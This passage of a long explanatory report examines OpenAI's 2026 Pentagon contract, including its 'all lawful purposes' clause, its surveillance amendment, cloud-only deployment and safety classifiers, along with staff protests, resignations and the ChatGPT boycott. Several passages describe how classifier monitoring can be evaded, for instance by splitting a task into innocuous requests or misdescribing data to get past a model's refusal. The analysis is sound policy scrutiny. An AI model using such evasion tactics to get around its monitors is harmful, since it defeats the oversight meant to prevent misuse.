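Some evidence supports Altman's suggestion, in the Bloomberg story that NDTV carried, that Anthropic had wanted a say in such decisions. The best evidence comes from a contract meeting on December 4, 2025, a month before the raid, rather than from the Palantir exchange. In the March 24 declaration, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at that meeting that it "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of the red lines. He based his claim that the company had asserted an "approval role in the operational decision chain" on this. On X, Michael said that fifteen witnesses had heard Amodei say, possibly in the same conversation, that he would consider an exception for an incoming missile attack.

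If Michael's account is accurate, his objection was reasonable. Under the "call us" arrangement, an Anthropic executive would have approved or rejected a military action while it was happening, which would have involved the company in that operation in a way that a flat ban would not. The offer was a concession on paper, and Anthropic may well have meant it as one, because a ban with exceptions leaves the Pentagon freer than a ban without them, but it was a bad arrangement for a missile attack. The call would have applied only to uses that Anthropic's contract otherwise prohibited, so it would not have given the company a say over strikes in general.

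Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, said under oath that the company never asked for a role in approving operations. She said it had offered contract wording under which its licence "does not grant or confer any right to control or veto" the Pentagon's lawful operational decisions. Michael objected that Heck had attended only a small part of the talks. Both could be right if the wording came after the December meeting. Either way, a company that wanted a veto would be unlikely to offer that clause.

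The timing also counts against Altman's suggestion. Fortune (2026) notes that the two sides disagree about what set off their dispute, but they were already at odds over red lines before the raid. In the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them and kept two, which were still under discussion when the talks ended. On March 4, the day after Altman's meeting, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". He discussed edits to a section on bulk data collection and to one short phrase, and none of the edits concerned who approves operations.

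So Altman's suggestion is weak evidence of what Anthropic wanted, though it is better supported as an account of what Pentagon officials believed, or said they believed. Altman had spent the previous week negotiating with the Pentagon and may have repeated its side of the story.

OpenAI and Anthropic had taken the same public position on particular operations. Amodei had, if anything, stated it more broadly, by ruling out a role for "any private company". Anthropic disagreed with the Pentagon over whether a contract could forbid two kinds of use that the law might allow. It disagreed with OpenAI over whether OpenAI's contract and safeguards really protected the red lines that both companies claimed to hold. Employees at the all-hands could not have learned from the line about Iran and Venezuela how OpenAI's deal differed from the one Anthropic had refused, because Amodei had conceded the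 same point five days earlier.

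## What control did OpenAI keep over military use of its models?

OpenAI kept a good deal of control over the product it supplies and much less over what the Pentagon may use it for. The company has published two paragraphs of the contract, two sentences of an amendment and a description of the safeguards around its models. The government has since released a heavily redacted version of the contract. The public has only OpenAI's word for the rest, including some of the strongest controls the company claims to have.

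### "All lawful purposes"

The published text begins by allowing the Pentagon to use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", provided the use fits the applicable law, the department's operational requirements and established protocols for safety and oversight. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, a clause-by-clause reading for the AI lab Answer.AI, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) write that these conditions add very little. "Applicable law" repeats "lawful", operational requirements are whatever the department needs, and the military could easily argue that it sets its own protocols.

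The main legal complaint about the deal is that this permission makes the red lines ineffective. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, could find only one restriction in the text beyond obeying the law: the Pentagon must follow its own policies, which it can change at any time. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a former Justice Department lawyer, increasingly thought that the terms "were not substantive restrictions" on the Pentagon. Howard and Versweyveld quote both critics, who were commenting on the text before OpenAI amended it.

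The permission follows Pentagon policy. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the key difference between OpenAI's approach and Anthropic's is who interprets the limits. Anthropic reportedly wanted outright prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI's limits refer to laws and Pentagon policies, and during an operation the government is "the first and often only interpreter" of those. OpenAI could dispute the government's reading afterwards, but a ruling might take months or years.

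OpenAI says it has never relied on the contract alone to protect the red lines. It describes a "multi-layered approach" that also includes technical safeguards, its own staff and existing law. That is a fair answer in principle, so each layer should be examined separately.

### The clause on autonomous weapons

OpenAI's red line on weapons has no conditions: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." But the contract prohibits using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI also has a red line on high-stakes automated decisions, but the contract covers only those that already need a human's approval.

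The contract then cites the January 25, 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The directive requires, among other things, rigorous testing to make sure these weapons work as intended in realistic conditions, but it does not ban them. Howard and Versweyveld argue that the contract only describes this requirement, without making it a promise to OpenAI.

OpenAI says it is confident that the Pentagon cannot use its models to power autonomous weapons, citing the safety stack, cloud-only deployment, the contract wording, existing law and OpenAI's own personnel. The safety stack and cloud-only deployment matter most, because the contract wording alone would leave a large gap. The March 2 amendment did not close that gap. Bullock, who welcomed it, pointed out that it did not deal with weapons and that OpenAI had not said it did.

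### The surveillance clauses and the March 2 amendment

The original contract required the Pentagon to handle Americans' "private information" in line with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with the main laws and orders on intelligence gathering. The Pentagon could not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of that information.

Amodei had warned about the obvious gap, which was that the government can legally buy records about Americans. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology made the same point to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*. Because the contract named only private information, it would have left location, browsing and financial data from brokers "up for grabs", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

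After the backlash, Altman asked Michael to rework the contract, and OpenAI published two new sentences on March 2. The first bars the Pentagon, in line with applicable laws, from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second adds that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The two sides had agreed on the wording but had not formally signed it when Axios first reported it, so the amendment may still have been unsigned at Altman's March 3 all-hands.

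The ban on using commercial datasets in this way was a real concession. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, wrote that it goes beyond current law. But a Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place."

OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use the company's services without a new agreement. Katrina Mulligan, who leads national security partnerships at OpenAI, told Nolan that the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency were also excluded. Over the weekend, she had reportedly told a colleague that the contract left out intelligence work under Title 50 of the US Code. Naming agencies is clearer, because the Defense Intelligence Agency works partly under Title 50 and partly under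 Title 10, which governs ordinary military activity, and the two kinds of work can look much the same.

The exclusion still has gaps. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026), Jake Laperruque, a surveillance specialist, asks whether intelligence officers on a joint task force could use the system, and whether an excluded agency could have another part of the Pentagon run its queries. OpenAI has not published the contract wording for the exclusion, only a statement that the Pentagon agreed to it.

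Critics also objected to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". The US government has for years described much of its collection of Americans' data as incidental, a by-product of programmes aimed at foreigners. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, calls such terms "weasel words". Tillipman says that if nobody defines "domestic surveillance", whether the Pentagon has complied may depend on how it describes a task rather than on how the task affects the people whose data is used.

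Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data generated by a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 percent of them were Americans, the command acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without "deliberate" tracking of any of them. The command is also not an intelligence agency, so the exclusion of the NSA and other intelligence agencies would not have applied to it.

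### What happens if the law changes

OpenAI said publicly that later changes in law or policy would not loosen these limits, because the contract refers to the relevant rules "as they exist today". When a user on X asked which words in the contract ensured this, Mulligan said that OpenAI had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

Howard and Versweyveld argue that the published wording does not tie the agreement to the law as it stood at an earlier date. A "lawful" use normally means one that is lawful when it happens. Parties who want to apply earlier law include a "freezing clause", and the published text has none. The unpublished part could contain one, though OpenAI would presumably have published its strongest language when it was being criticized.

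They also rely on Supreme Court cases, which fit less well. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a couple lost the free lifetime passes a railroad had given them in 1871, because Congress had since banned free passes. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), Congress took away favourable accounting treatment that regulators had promised to savings banks. The new law applied anyway, and the only question was whether the government owed damages.

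In both cases a new law took away something a contract had promised, whereas OpenAI's problem would be a new law or policy that allows more. If Congress legalised every kind of autonomous weapon, a promise not to use OpenAI's models in them would neither obstruct Congress nor become illegal to keep. So careful drafting could probably have protected OpenAI, at least on paper. The drafting argument is stronger, and it is enough to make OpenAI's public assurance doubtful.

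The weapons clause is the hardest to judge because it cites the directive by date. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) could see a case that this locks in the 2023 version, but was very confident that the original surveillance paragraph locks in nothing.

### Cloud-only deployment, classifiers and engineers

Under cloud-only deployment, OpenAI's models run in data centres, not on "edge" devices such as drones or aircraft. OpenAI argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device.

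That is partly right, because a drone that has lost its connection could not use an OpenAI model to pick a target. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to a weapon over a network. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought the restriction made no difference because this kind of work would happen in the cloud anyway. The restriction also doesn't hinder surveillance, since a data centre is the natural place to analyse millions of records.

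Running the model in the cloud also lets OpenAI keep its own software between the user and the model, which is probably more important. That software includes classifiers, programs that flag forbidden use. OpenAI says it can run and update them, and that the setup lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed."

Classifiers check what a user types and what the model produces. They can detect a request that resembles a forbidden one, and OpenAI could set them to block it or alert someone. They are much worse at detecting purpose. A list of coordinates might be for an airstrike or an aid delivery, and a user who splits a job into small, ordinary requests may never trigger a flag.

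OpenAI also promised to provide engineers with security clearances to help the government, and to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop". These staff might recognise a misuse that software misses. But the released contract text describes engineers who mainly help government staff set up and use the system, and who may work in "warfighting support settings" that include the combatant commands, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). An OpenAI engineer at Central Command could therefore know a lot about an operation but have no say in it. Secrecy rules would also normally stop that engineer from describing a worrying use to colleagues without clearance, possibly including the executives who would have to act.

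OpenAI contrasted these controls with those of rivals that "relied primarily on usage policies". Mowshowitz, who drew partly on private sources, disputes this, saying that Anthropic's classified deployment also had trained refusals, classifiers and engineers who could monitor queries. Yet the court in Anthropic's lawsuit found that the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If both accounts are right, a supplier can have classifiers and engineers and still see little of how its model is used. OpenAI may be better placed to monitor use, because it says that it runs the safety stack itself, whereas the military used Claude through Palantir.

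Altman was describing a plan on March 3. Mowshowitz wrote around then that OpenAI's model was not yet ready for the classified networks, and Nolan described the technical safeguards as systems that OpenAI "plans to build".

### Refusals and the right to terminate

At the February 27 all-hands, Altman made two promises that go further than the published contract. According to Goldman, he said that OpenAI would keep control of which models it deploys and where, and that the government would not force OpenAI to make a model do a task it had refused.

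Choosing the models is a substantial power. OpenAI could hold back a model it thought too unreliable for targeting, or supply one trained to decline certain work. The promise about refusals would keep OpenAI from having to reverse such a choice under pressure. But Altman was describing a deal that was still emerging, and neither promise appears in the clauses OpenAI published. OpenAI's page says it has "full discretion" over the safety stack, which is consistent with both.

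Tillipman asks which would prevail if the safety stack blocked a lawful use that the red lines don't prohibit, the block or the Pentagon's right to all lawful uses. Nothing published answers this. In a January memo, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which suggests the Pentagon would want its right to prevail. Mowshowitz reports a belief among the negotiating parties that, under an "all lawful use" contract, it would be illegal to deliberately build a safety stack to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests, though he does not vouch for it.

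On that view, the contract's specific prohibitions matter a great deal even if no court enforces them, because they give OpenAI a legitimate reason to build a block against the prohibited uses. Mowshowitz thinks the March 2 amendment gives it such a reason for surveillance. Tillipman (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's control of the cloud and the safety stack may in practice limit the Pentagon more than the clauses Anthropic wanted would have. That is plausible as long as the Pentagon accepts that control.

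OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government breaks it, "as with any contract". Under the usual procurement rules, however, a contractor in a dispute generally has to keep working and claim money later. The Pentagon buys many AI prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which are looser and give the parties only the termination rights they negotiated. Tillipman identifies Anthropic's 2025 prototype contract as one of these. OpenAI's is very likely another, but its termination terms are not public.

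OpenAI would also have to discover the misuse before it could terminate, and the government might not let a supplier withdraw. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep the model until it had a replacement.

### Illustration: ranking targets for a strike

In a hypothetical case, a planner at Central Command gives an OpenAI model intelligence reports on forty military sites in a country the United States is bombing. The planner asks it to rank the sites by how much destroying them would weaken the enemy's air defences. A human commander will approve each strike.

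The request falls within "all lawful purposes" if the targets are lawful. It does not breach the weapons clause, because the model is not directing a weapon. Nor does it breach the clause on high-stakes decisions, because the commander still decides. The commander's review might be cursory. Laperruque notes that Israeli personnel using a targeting system called Lavender spent less than a minute on each AI-generated target, and one described the human role as "a stamp of approval". But the published clauses set no minimum for how carefully a human must review each target.

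Cloud-only deployment does not prevent a planner from getting a ranking, because a ranking is just text. A classifier checking for breaches of the three red lines would find none. An OpenAI engineer at the command might even help the planner get a better answer.

The model itself could refuse a request. The Intercept reports that the consumer version of ChatGPT refused to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. If OpenAI supplied the military with a model that behaved the same way, the February 27 promise would prevent the Pentagon from making OpenAI change it. But the Pentagon could complain that OpenAI was blocking a lawful use that no red line covers, and buy another company's model.

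That refusal to rank targets would apply whether OpenAI's staff supported the war or opposed it. If employees thought a particular campaign was a terrible idea, OpenAI would have no clause to cite, which is the position Altman described with his examples of Iran and Venezuela.

Under the word "lawful", OpenAI could object to helping with an attack aimed at civilians, which would be a war crime and so outside the permission. The word gives it no grounds to object that a strike is unwise or a war unjust. The government would also decide first whether an attack was lawful. Laperruque points to the US strikes on boats in the Caribbean, which went ahead despite extensive legal analysis that they were unlawful.

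### Illustration: tracking Americans with purchased location data

Suppose an Army unit buys phone location records from a data broker and asks the model to identify the phones at a protest in an American city, work out where their owners live and follow their movements for a month.

The purchase may well be legal, so the original contract might have allowed the request. The amendment gives OpenAI a direct objection, because the unit is deliberately using commercially acquired data to track people in the United States, most of them presumably Americans, which is almost exactly what the new wording prohibits. OpenAI could build a classifier to catch such requests, let the model refuse them, and point to the contract if the Pentagon complained. If the Pentagon carried on, OpenAI would have grounds to claim a breach.

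In a post that thezvi reproduces, Carson played an "evil" Pentagon general counsel to show how the Pentagon's lawyers might interpret the amendment. On this reading, analysing purchased records would not count as "surveillance", because the amendment cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, where the word refers to intercepting communications. A single question, such as who visited a mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York, would not count as "tracking" or "monitoring" either, because those words imply following a target over time.

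These arguments are weak when applied to the month-long version, which is tracking in any sense of the word. They also make the phrase about "use" of commercial data almost redundant, and courts tend to avoid such readings. They are stronger when applied to the single question. Carson offered them as a worst case, and thought the amendment was an improvement if both sides acted in good faith.

OpenAI would be in a much weaker position if the facts were slightly different. If the unit bought a worldwide dataset to look for foreign fighters, and it happened to include a million Americans, the Pentagon could call any analysis of those Americans incidental. That analysis would also be harder to detect, because a phone's advertising identifier does not show the owner's nationality.

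OpenAI can argue that the surveillance would breach the contract because the amendment prohibits that category of use, regardless of who does it or why. The target-ranking request does not fall into any prohibited category, and the contract gives OpenAI no role in assessing the operation behind it.

### The "minimal refusal rates" records

In September 2026 The Intercept published records suggesting that the Pentagon had wanted OpenAI's models to refuse as little as possible. The outlet obtained the records through a freedom of information lawsuit. They concern "P00003", an expanded version of the 2025 prototype contract.

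That version listed work on "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models that are designed for national security uses and "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government agreed to an expanded version with the same label in the document they signed on February 6.

OpenAI said it had never agreed to the phrase. Its spokesperson Nate Evans said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI rejected the language, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI."

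The government's handling of the records makes the denial harder to assess. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version, said hours later to disregard that, and said days later that it was not the final version. The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no firm date. OpenAI did not provide the full contract either.

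OpenAI's account is probably true. Its denial was specific, the Pentagon backed it, and releasing the correct document would expose a lie. But the denials concern only a phrase, and a contract can require similar behaviour in other words. The February 27 version has the same heading about testing and refining mission models, and all the text under it is redacted. The records do show that the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals while it was pressing Anthropic to drop its restrictions.

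Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, read the phrase as likely meaning "little or no safeguards". It could also mean that the model answers questions a consumer chatbot would refuse, which analysts need when they study chemical weapons or plan air defences. The US public health agency had run into such refusals with Claude. A model could refuse very little while separate classifiers block requests that cross the red lines. OpenAI had said in February that it would not supply "guardrails off" models or remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work. Low refusal rates would fit that promise only if the other safeguards worked well.

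### The classified deployment since March

There is little later evidence about how the classified system works. ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's product on GenAI.mil, is a different deployment for unclassified work such as planning, logistics and administration, so Vincent's account of it reveals little about the safeguards on secret networks.

In May the Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI and several other companies to put AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals*. The announcement does not show whether OpenAI's February terms changed. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that, as of September 11, the department was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's products by October, and that officials described early deployments of "military-tuned"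 models. That description resembles the "mission models" in OpenAI's paperwork, but it would also suit other suppliers' models.

OpenAI continued to describe its limits as firm. Evans told The Intercept in September that the company's tools refuse uses that cross the red lines, and that the signed agreement reflects those restrictions. He listed the ban on directing autonomous weapons but did not mention the condition attached to it in the published clause. Either the signed agreement has stronger wording that OpenAI has not released, or Evans was summarising the red line rather than the contract.

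Outsiders have little means of finding out how much control OpenAI kept. When The Intercept (2026) asked about the contract in March, an OpenAI spokesperson replied with links to Altman's earlier statements. Bullock thought it reasonable that a defence contractor might not be allowed to publish such a contract, but said that this left the public to decide whether to trust OpenAI. EFF argued that secret agreements and technical assurances have never been enough to restrain surveillance agencies.

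The February 27 contract includes a section titled "System Oversight", which might explain what OpenAI can monitor and who makes the final decision when a safeguard blocks a lawful request, but the government redacted all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the released xAI and Google documents, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified agreements, so OpenAI may not be the only company with one.

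## How did staff, rivals and the public respond?

Most of the published reaction was to the February 27 deal, and far fewer people responded to Altman telling staff on March 3, "You don't get to weigh in on that". Much of the reaction came before that meeting. Employees had already signed open letters and criticised the contract on X, and the consumer boycott was three days old. Amodei's attack on OpenAI became public the day after the meeting, but he had written it the previous Friday.

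### Staff letters and posts before the meeting

Employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided" in solidarity with Anthropic on February 26, Axios reported. They asked their leaders to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands for permission to use the two companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight.

Reports give different signature counts for the open letter supporting Anthropic because people kept signing it. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* gives nearly 50 names from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. By the time OpenAI announced its deal on Friday night, 96 of its employees had signed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI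 Leadership Defends Deal With Pentagon as Employees Wait in Limbo*. By March 10, the total for both companies had reached nearly 900, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026).

Those 96 people signed before OpenAI's contract was announced, so they were not protesting against it. They weren't clearly opposing their employer either, because Altman had told staff that same Thursday that he shared Anthropic's red lines. Many OpenAI employees, including vice presidents and department heads, also signed a second letter asking the Pentagon to withdraw Anthropic's supply chain risk label. Signing this letter carried little risk because Altman opposed the label too.

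Criticism of the deal itself began on Saturday, when Sarah Shoker, a former OpenAI geopolitics researcher, wrote on Substack that the defence industry does not agree on what counts as adequate human supervision of an autonomous weapon in practice. On Monday morning, before the amendment, the research scientist Aidan McLaughlin posted on X that he personally did not think the deal was "worth it", according to Gold. He later posted that the internal debate was "overwhelming", but that he was proud to work somewhere people could speak their minds.

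Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, wanted "independent legal counsel" to analyse the new language in the amendment that Altman announced on Monday, Gold reported. She later reposted legal analyses that differed on whether the amendment secured the red lines.

A current employee who spoke to Gold anonymously said that many colleagues "really respect" Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon. The employee said many also saw a need to support the government while the United States competes with China in AI, but felt that OpenAI had rushed a very important contract. "It’s partly how it was perceived, how it was communicated," the employee said. This is one person's account of a large staff, but it fits the public posts, which attacked this deal rather than military work in general. According to news reports and social media, activists wrote the chalk messages outside OpenAI's San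 Francisco office that Monday, including "Where are your redlines?"

### Staff after the meeting

Altman had already made most of his argument publicly in a question session on X on Saturday. He wrote that Anthropic "may have wanted more operational control than we did". He said he didn't like the surveillance of foreigners but respected the democratic process, adding, "I don’t think this is up to me to decide."

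Gold reports that on the day of the meeting, some employees were frustrated that observers were portraying Anthropic as heroic when it had worked for years with the Pentagon and Palantir under little scrutiny. They had a point, given Claude's reported use in Venezuela and Iran. But we can't tell from their frustration what they thought of Altman's remark.

Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who works on safety, tried to calm colleagues by explaining the deal in more detail, as did Altman and Mulligan, The Information reported. After the amendment, Barak also defended the deal publicly, in a personal capacity, in his essay *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Barak, 2026).

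Barak's defence was reluctant. He would rather AI companies worked on science, health care and education before anything to do with weapons or spying, and if somebody had to do that work, he'd have preferred it to be another company. He thought critics were parsing the contract's wording too closely, and that a shared understanding between OpenAI and the Pentagon about permitted uses was what mattered. He was glad that the intelligence agencies were excluded for now, and said OpenAI's leaders had committed to announcing any change publicly. He wrote of the contract's safeguards that "it is too soon to know if they are sufficient".

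Barak's main worry was AI that helps a government control its own citizens. He imagined a tax agency whose leaders order its AI agents to audit the leaders' political enemies. A human auditor who reads the news after work may realise what is happening, but a model that sees one file at a time may have no way to know that someone chose the target for political reasons.

Readers challenged Barak in the comments. One doubted that the Pentagon would act in good faith, given how it had treated Anthropic, and argued that OpenAI needed a contract strong enough to win in court. Another thought even 50 percent confidence that OpenAI could stop a determined Pentagon was a big stretch, because surveillance can look just like ordinary data analysis. Barak accepted that the risk was real, but replied that getting around the safeguards undetected on the scale needed for *mass* surveillance would be harder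 than doing it once.

The exchange closest to the March 3 remark began when a commenter accused Barak of staying at a lab that was helping to wage "an aggressive war disapproved by most of the US". Barak answered that OpenAI was not helping with the war in Iran and that its deployment had not yet begun. He would not say he was "OK" with such a use. But he called an elected government taking an action he disagreed with, including going to war, "a whole different matter" from a government using his system to undermine democracy and stay in power.

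That is very close to Altman's position. Barak's reasoning was that the firmest limits should apply to uses that would stop voters from correcting the government's other mistakes. The commenter, who is not American, replied that Barak was helping to give the US government "the power to do anything it wants to me". Foreigners can't vote in American elections, so relying on voters to correct the government protects them much less.

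Barak thought OpenAI was still responsible for how well its models work, even if it left decisions about wars to the government. He thought the military might eventually use them to help people select targets, which he called "a very heavy burden". He wrote that it was up to OpenAI not to expand into that use without very extensive testing.

### Resignations and the court brief

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI since November 2024, announced her resignation on X on Saturday, March 7. She stepped down on "principle", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). She accepted that AI matters for national security, but wrote that letting the government watch Americans without a judge's oversight and letting machines kill without a human's approval were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they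 got".

OpenAI's hardware leader, who resigned after the company's deal with the Pentagon, called the issue "a governance concern first and foremost" in a later post and said that such matters are too important to rush (The Next Web, 2026). She also wrote that OpenAI had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined", but expressed "deep respect" for Altman, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI hardware leader resigns after deal with Pentagon*.

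Her complaint was therefore about how OpenAI made the decision. None of these statements mentions Altman's line about Iran and Venezuela or includes a request for staff to have a say in military operations. She had good grounds for her point about guardrails. On Wednesday, March 4, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national security policy, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". A three-month implementation period was meant for settling open questions, including the technical safeguards and the specific uses, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*.

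Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research, also left OpenAI that week, to join Anthropic, but his departure is harder to connect to the Pentagon. He said he wanted to return to hands-on research in reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, and that many of the people he most trusted had gone to Anthropic, according to exchange4media's *OpenAI's VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026). He also looked forward to supporting friends there "at this important time", which may refer to the dispute. But he didn't give the deal as a reason, and people often move between these companies.

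More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic within hours of the company suing the government. An amicus brief lets outsiders to a lawsuit give the judge their views. Nolan reports that the employees signed in a personal capacity and warned that punishing a leading AI company would hurt American competitiveness in AI and beyond. The best-known signatory was Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. OpenAI also opposed the label, so its employees were again helping a competitor without contradicting their employer's stated policy.

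### What influence did staff have?

Staff pressure probably helped bring about the March 2 amendment. Altman first wrote his apology as a memo to employees, and he called an all-hands meeting to answer their questions, so he was clearly worried about their reaction.

But lawyers, civil liberties groups and customers were pushing at the same time as employees, and no public evidence shows how much influence each group had. The amendment suggests that the outside lawyers mattered at least as much as employees, because its main addition closed the gap on data from brokers that those lawyers and Amodei had identified. The staff letter had raised autonomous killing as well as surveillance, and the amendment did nothing about weapons.

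Some of OpenAI's safeguards were not a response to the protests over the deal. On February 27, before the announcement, a source told Axios that OpenAI wanted cloud-only deployment, researchers with security clearances and the ability to keep strengthening its monitoring.

The "all lawful purposes" standard also remained, and independent lawyers still could not read the whole contract. The February 26 letter's signatories wanted OpenAI to refuse permission for two uses. OpenAI says it did refuse, but critics think the contract's wording gives much of that permission anyway, so whether the letter failed depends on interpretation.

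Staff seem to have had more leverage at Anthropic than at OpenAI. According to The Decoder, Reuters reported that Amodei could not be seen to give in "without alienating a core group of employees and consumers". OpenAI had already signed its contract, so its employees had less obvious power over it. They may have had more power over the safeguards, because they had to build them and the terms were still open after the meeting.

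### Amodei's "safety theater" memo

On Wednesday, March 4, The Information published a 1,600-word memo that Amodei had sent to more than 2,000 Anthropic employees. Amodei wrote it on Friday, February 27, as The Information's *TITV Breaking News* (2026) makes clear. It therefore wasn't a response to Altman's March 3 all-hands, though it looked like one, or to the amended contract.

Amodei called Altman's public statements "straight up lies" and accused him of undercutting public support for Anthropic, which would make it easier for the administration to punish the company. He judged safeguards like OpenAI's to be "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. The percentages are an impression, but he gave technical reasons for doubting the safeguards. He said models lack information about whether a human will review their output or whether the data they are analysing comes from Americans,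 and users can often get past a refusal by misdescribing the data.

This objection is serious, and Barak's readers raised much the same one. It is weaker against safeguards outside the model, such as engineers who know what a unit is working on. Amodei also mocked a classifier that Palantir had offered to both companies, saying Palantir seemed to think Anthropic's problem was unhappy employees who needed placating. That criticism may not apply to OpenAI, which, according to a person The Decoder cites, was not working with Palantir on Pentagon projects.

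In the rest of the memo, Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise", as he said Altman had. He wanted to stop Altman's account from persuading OpenAI's employees, whom he called "sort of a gullible bunch".

Amodei's insult to OpenAI's staff lost him support among people who had broadly sided with Anthropic. They pointed out that many OpenAI employees had signed letters backing Anthropic's red lines (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). The next day, March 5, Amodei apologised for the memo's tone. He said he had written it within hours of the ban, the supply chain announcement and OpenAI's deal, and that it was out of date and did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He did not say which of its claims he still believed.

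Altman said on the same day that it is "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Nolan took this as a veiled reply to the memo. Altman was also repeating in public the principle behind what he had told his staff two days before. But nobody had shown that Anthropic was abandoning a democratic norm by declining a contract.

### Reactions to the remark itself

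The press mostly presented the remark as damaging. Many headlines overstated it, so some readers were probably angry about a claim Altman didn't make.

People used to defence work, such as the think tank analyst Jerry McGinn, had reason to find the remark obvious. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, defended a similar principle that week. A Fortune headline of March 6 quotes him telling Silicon Valley to "Stick to a position that this is in the hands of the people". He was addressing the wider dispute, so the quote isn't direct evidence of his view of Altman's remark.

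People could also praise Anthropic without disagreeing with Altman. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was "applaudable" for a company to stand up to the government for its ethics and business choices. A company can do that by refusing a contract, as Anthropic did, without claiming any role in deciding whom the military attacks.

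Neither the Pentagon nor any member of Congress seems to have responded publicly to Altman's remark. The Pentagon had little reason to, because he had stated the Pentagon's own position. Michael did discuss refusals on a podcast on Friday, March 6, but in Fortune's account he was talking about Anthropic.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

The boycott's best-known figure is a 295 percent jump in ChatGPT uninstalls, which came from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use, and was spread by news outlets such as TechCrunch. According to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), the figure covers only the US app and compares Saturday, February 28, with the day before. Nearly four times as many people removed the app on Saturday as on Friday. The average day-over-day change in the previous month had been 9 percent. From February 28 to March 3, uninstalls averaged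 200 percent above the previous 30 days, or about three times the usual level.

Lee's post doesn't give the number of uninstalls, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. If very few people delete ChatGPT on a normal day, four times as many could still be a tiny share of its users. Other figures in the post suggest that use fell much less. ChatGPT's daily active users in the United States dropped 13 percent on Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday, but were only 2 percent below the previous week's level. Worldwide, they rose 3 percent on Monday.

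Lee also reports that visits to ChatGPT's US website on Sunday, March 1, were 17 percent below the previous week. The date given for comparison, February 23, was a Monday. If Sensor Tower used that day, much of the drop may be because people do less work and homework at weekends.

One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store rose 775 percent on Saturday, then doubled on Sunday. The reviews are a good sign of anger, but they don't reliably show how many customers left, since people can post one and keep using the app.

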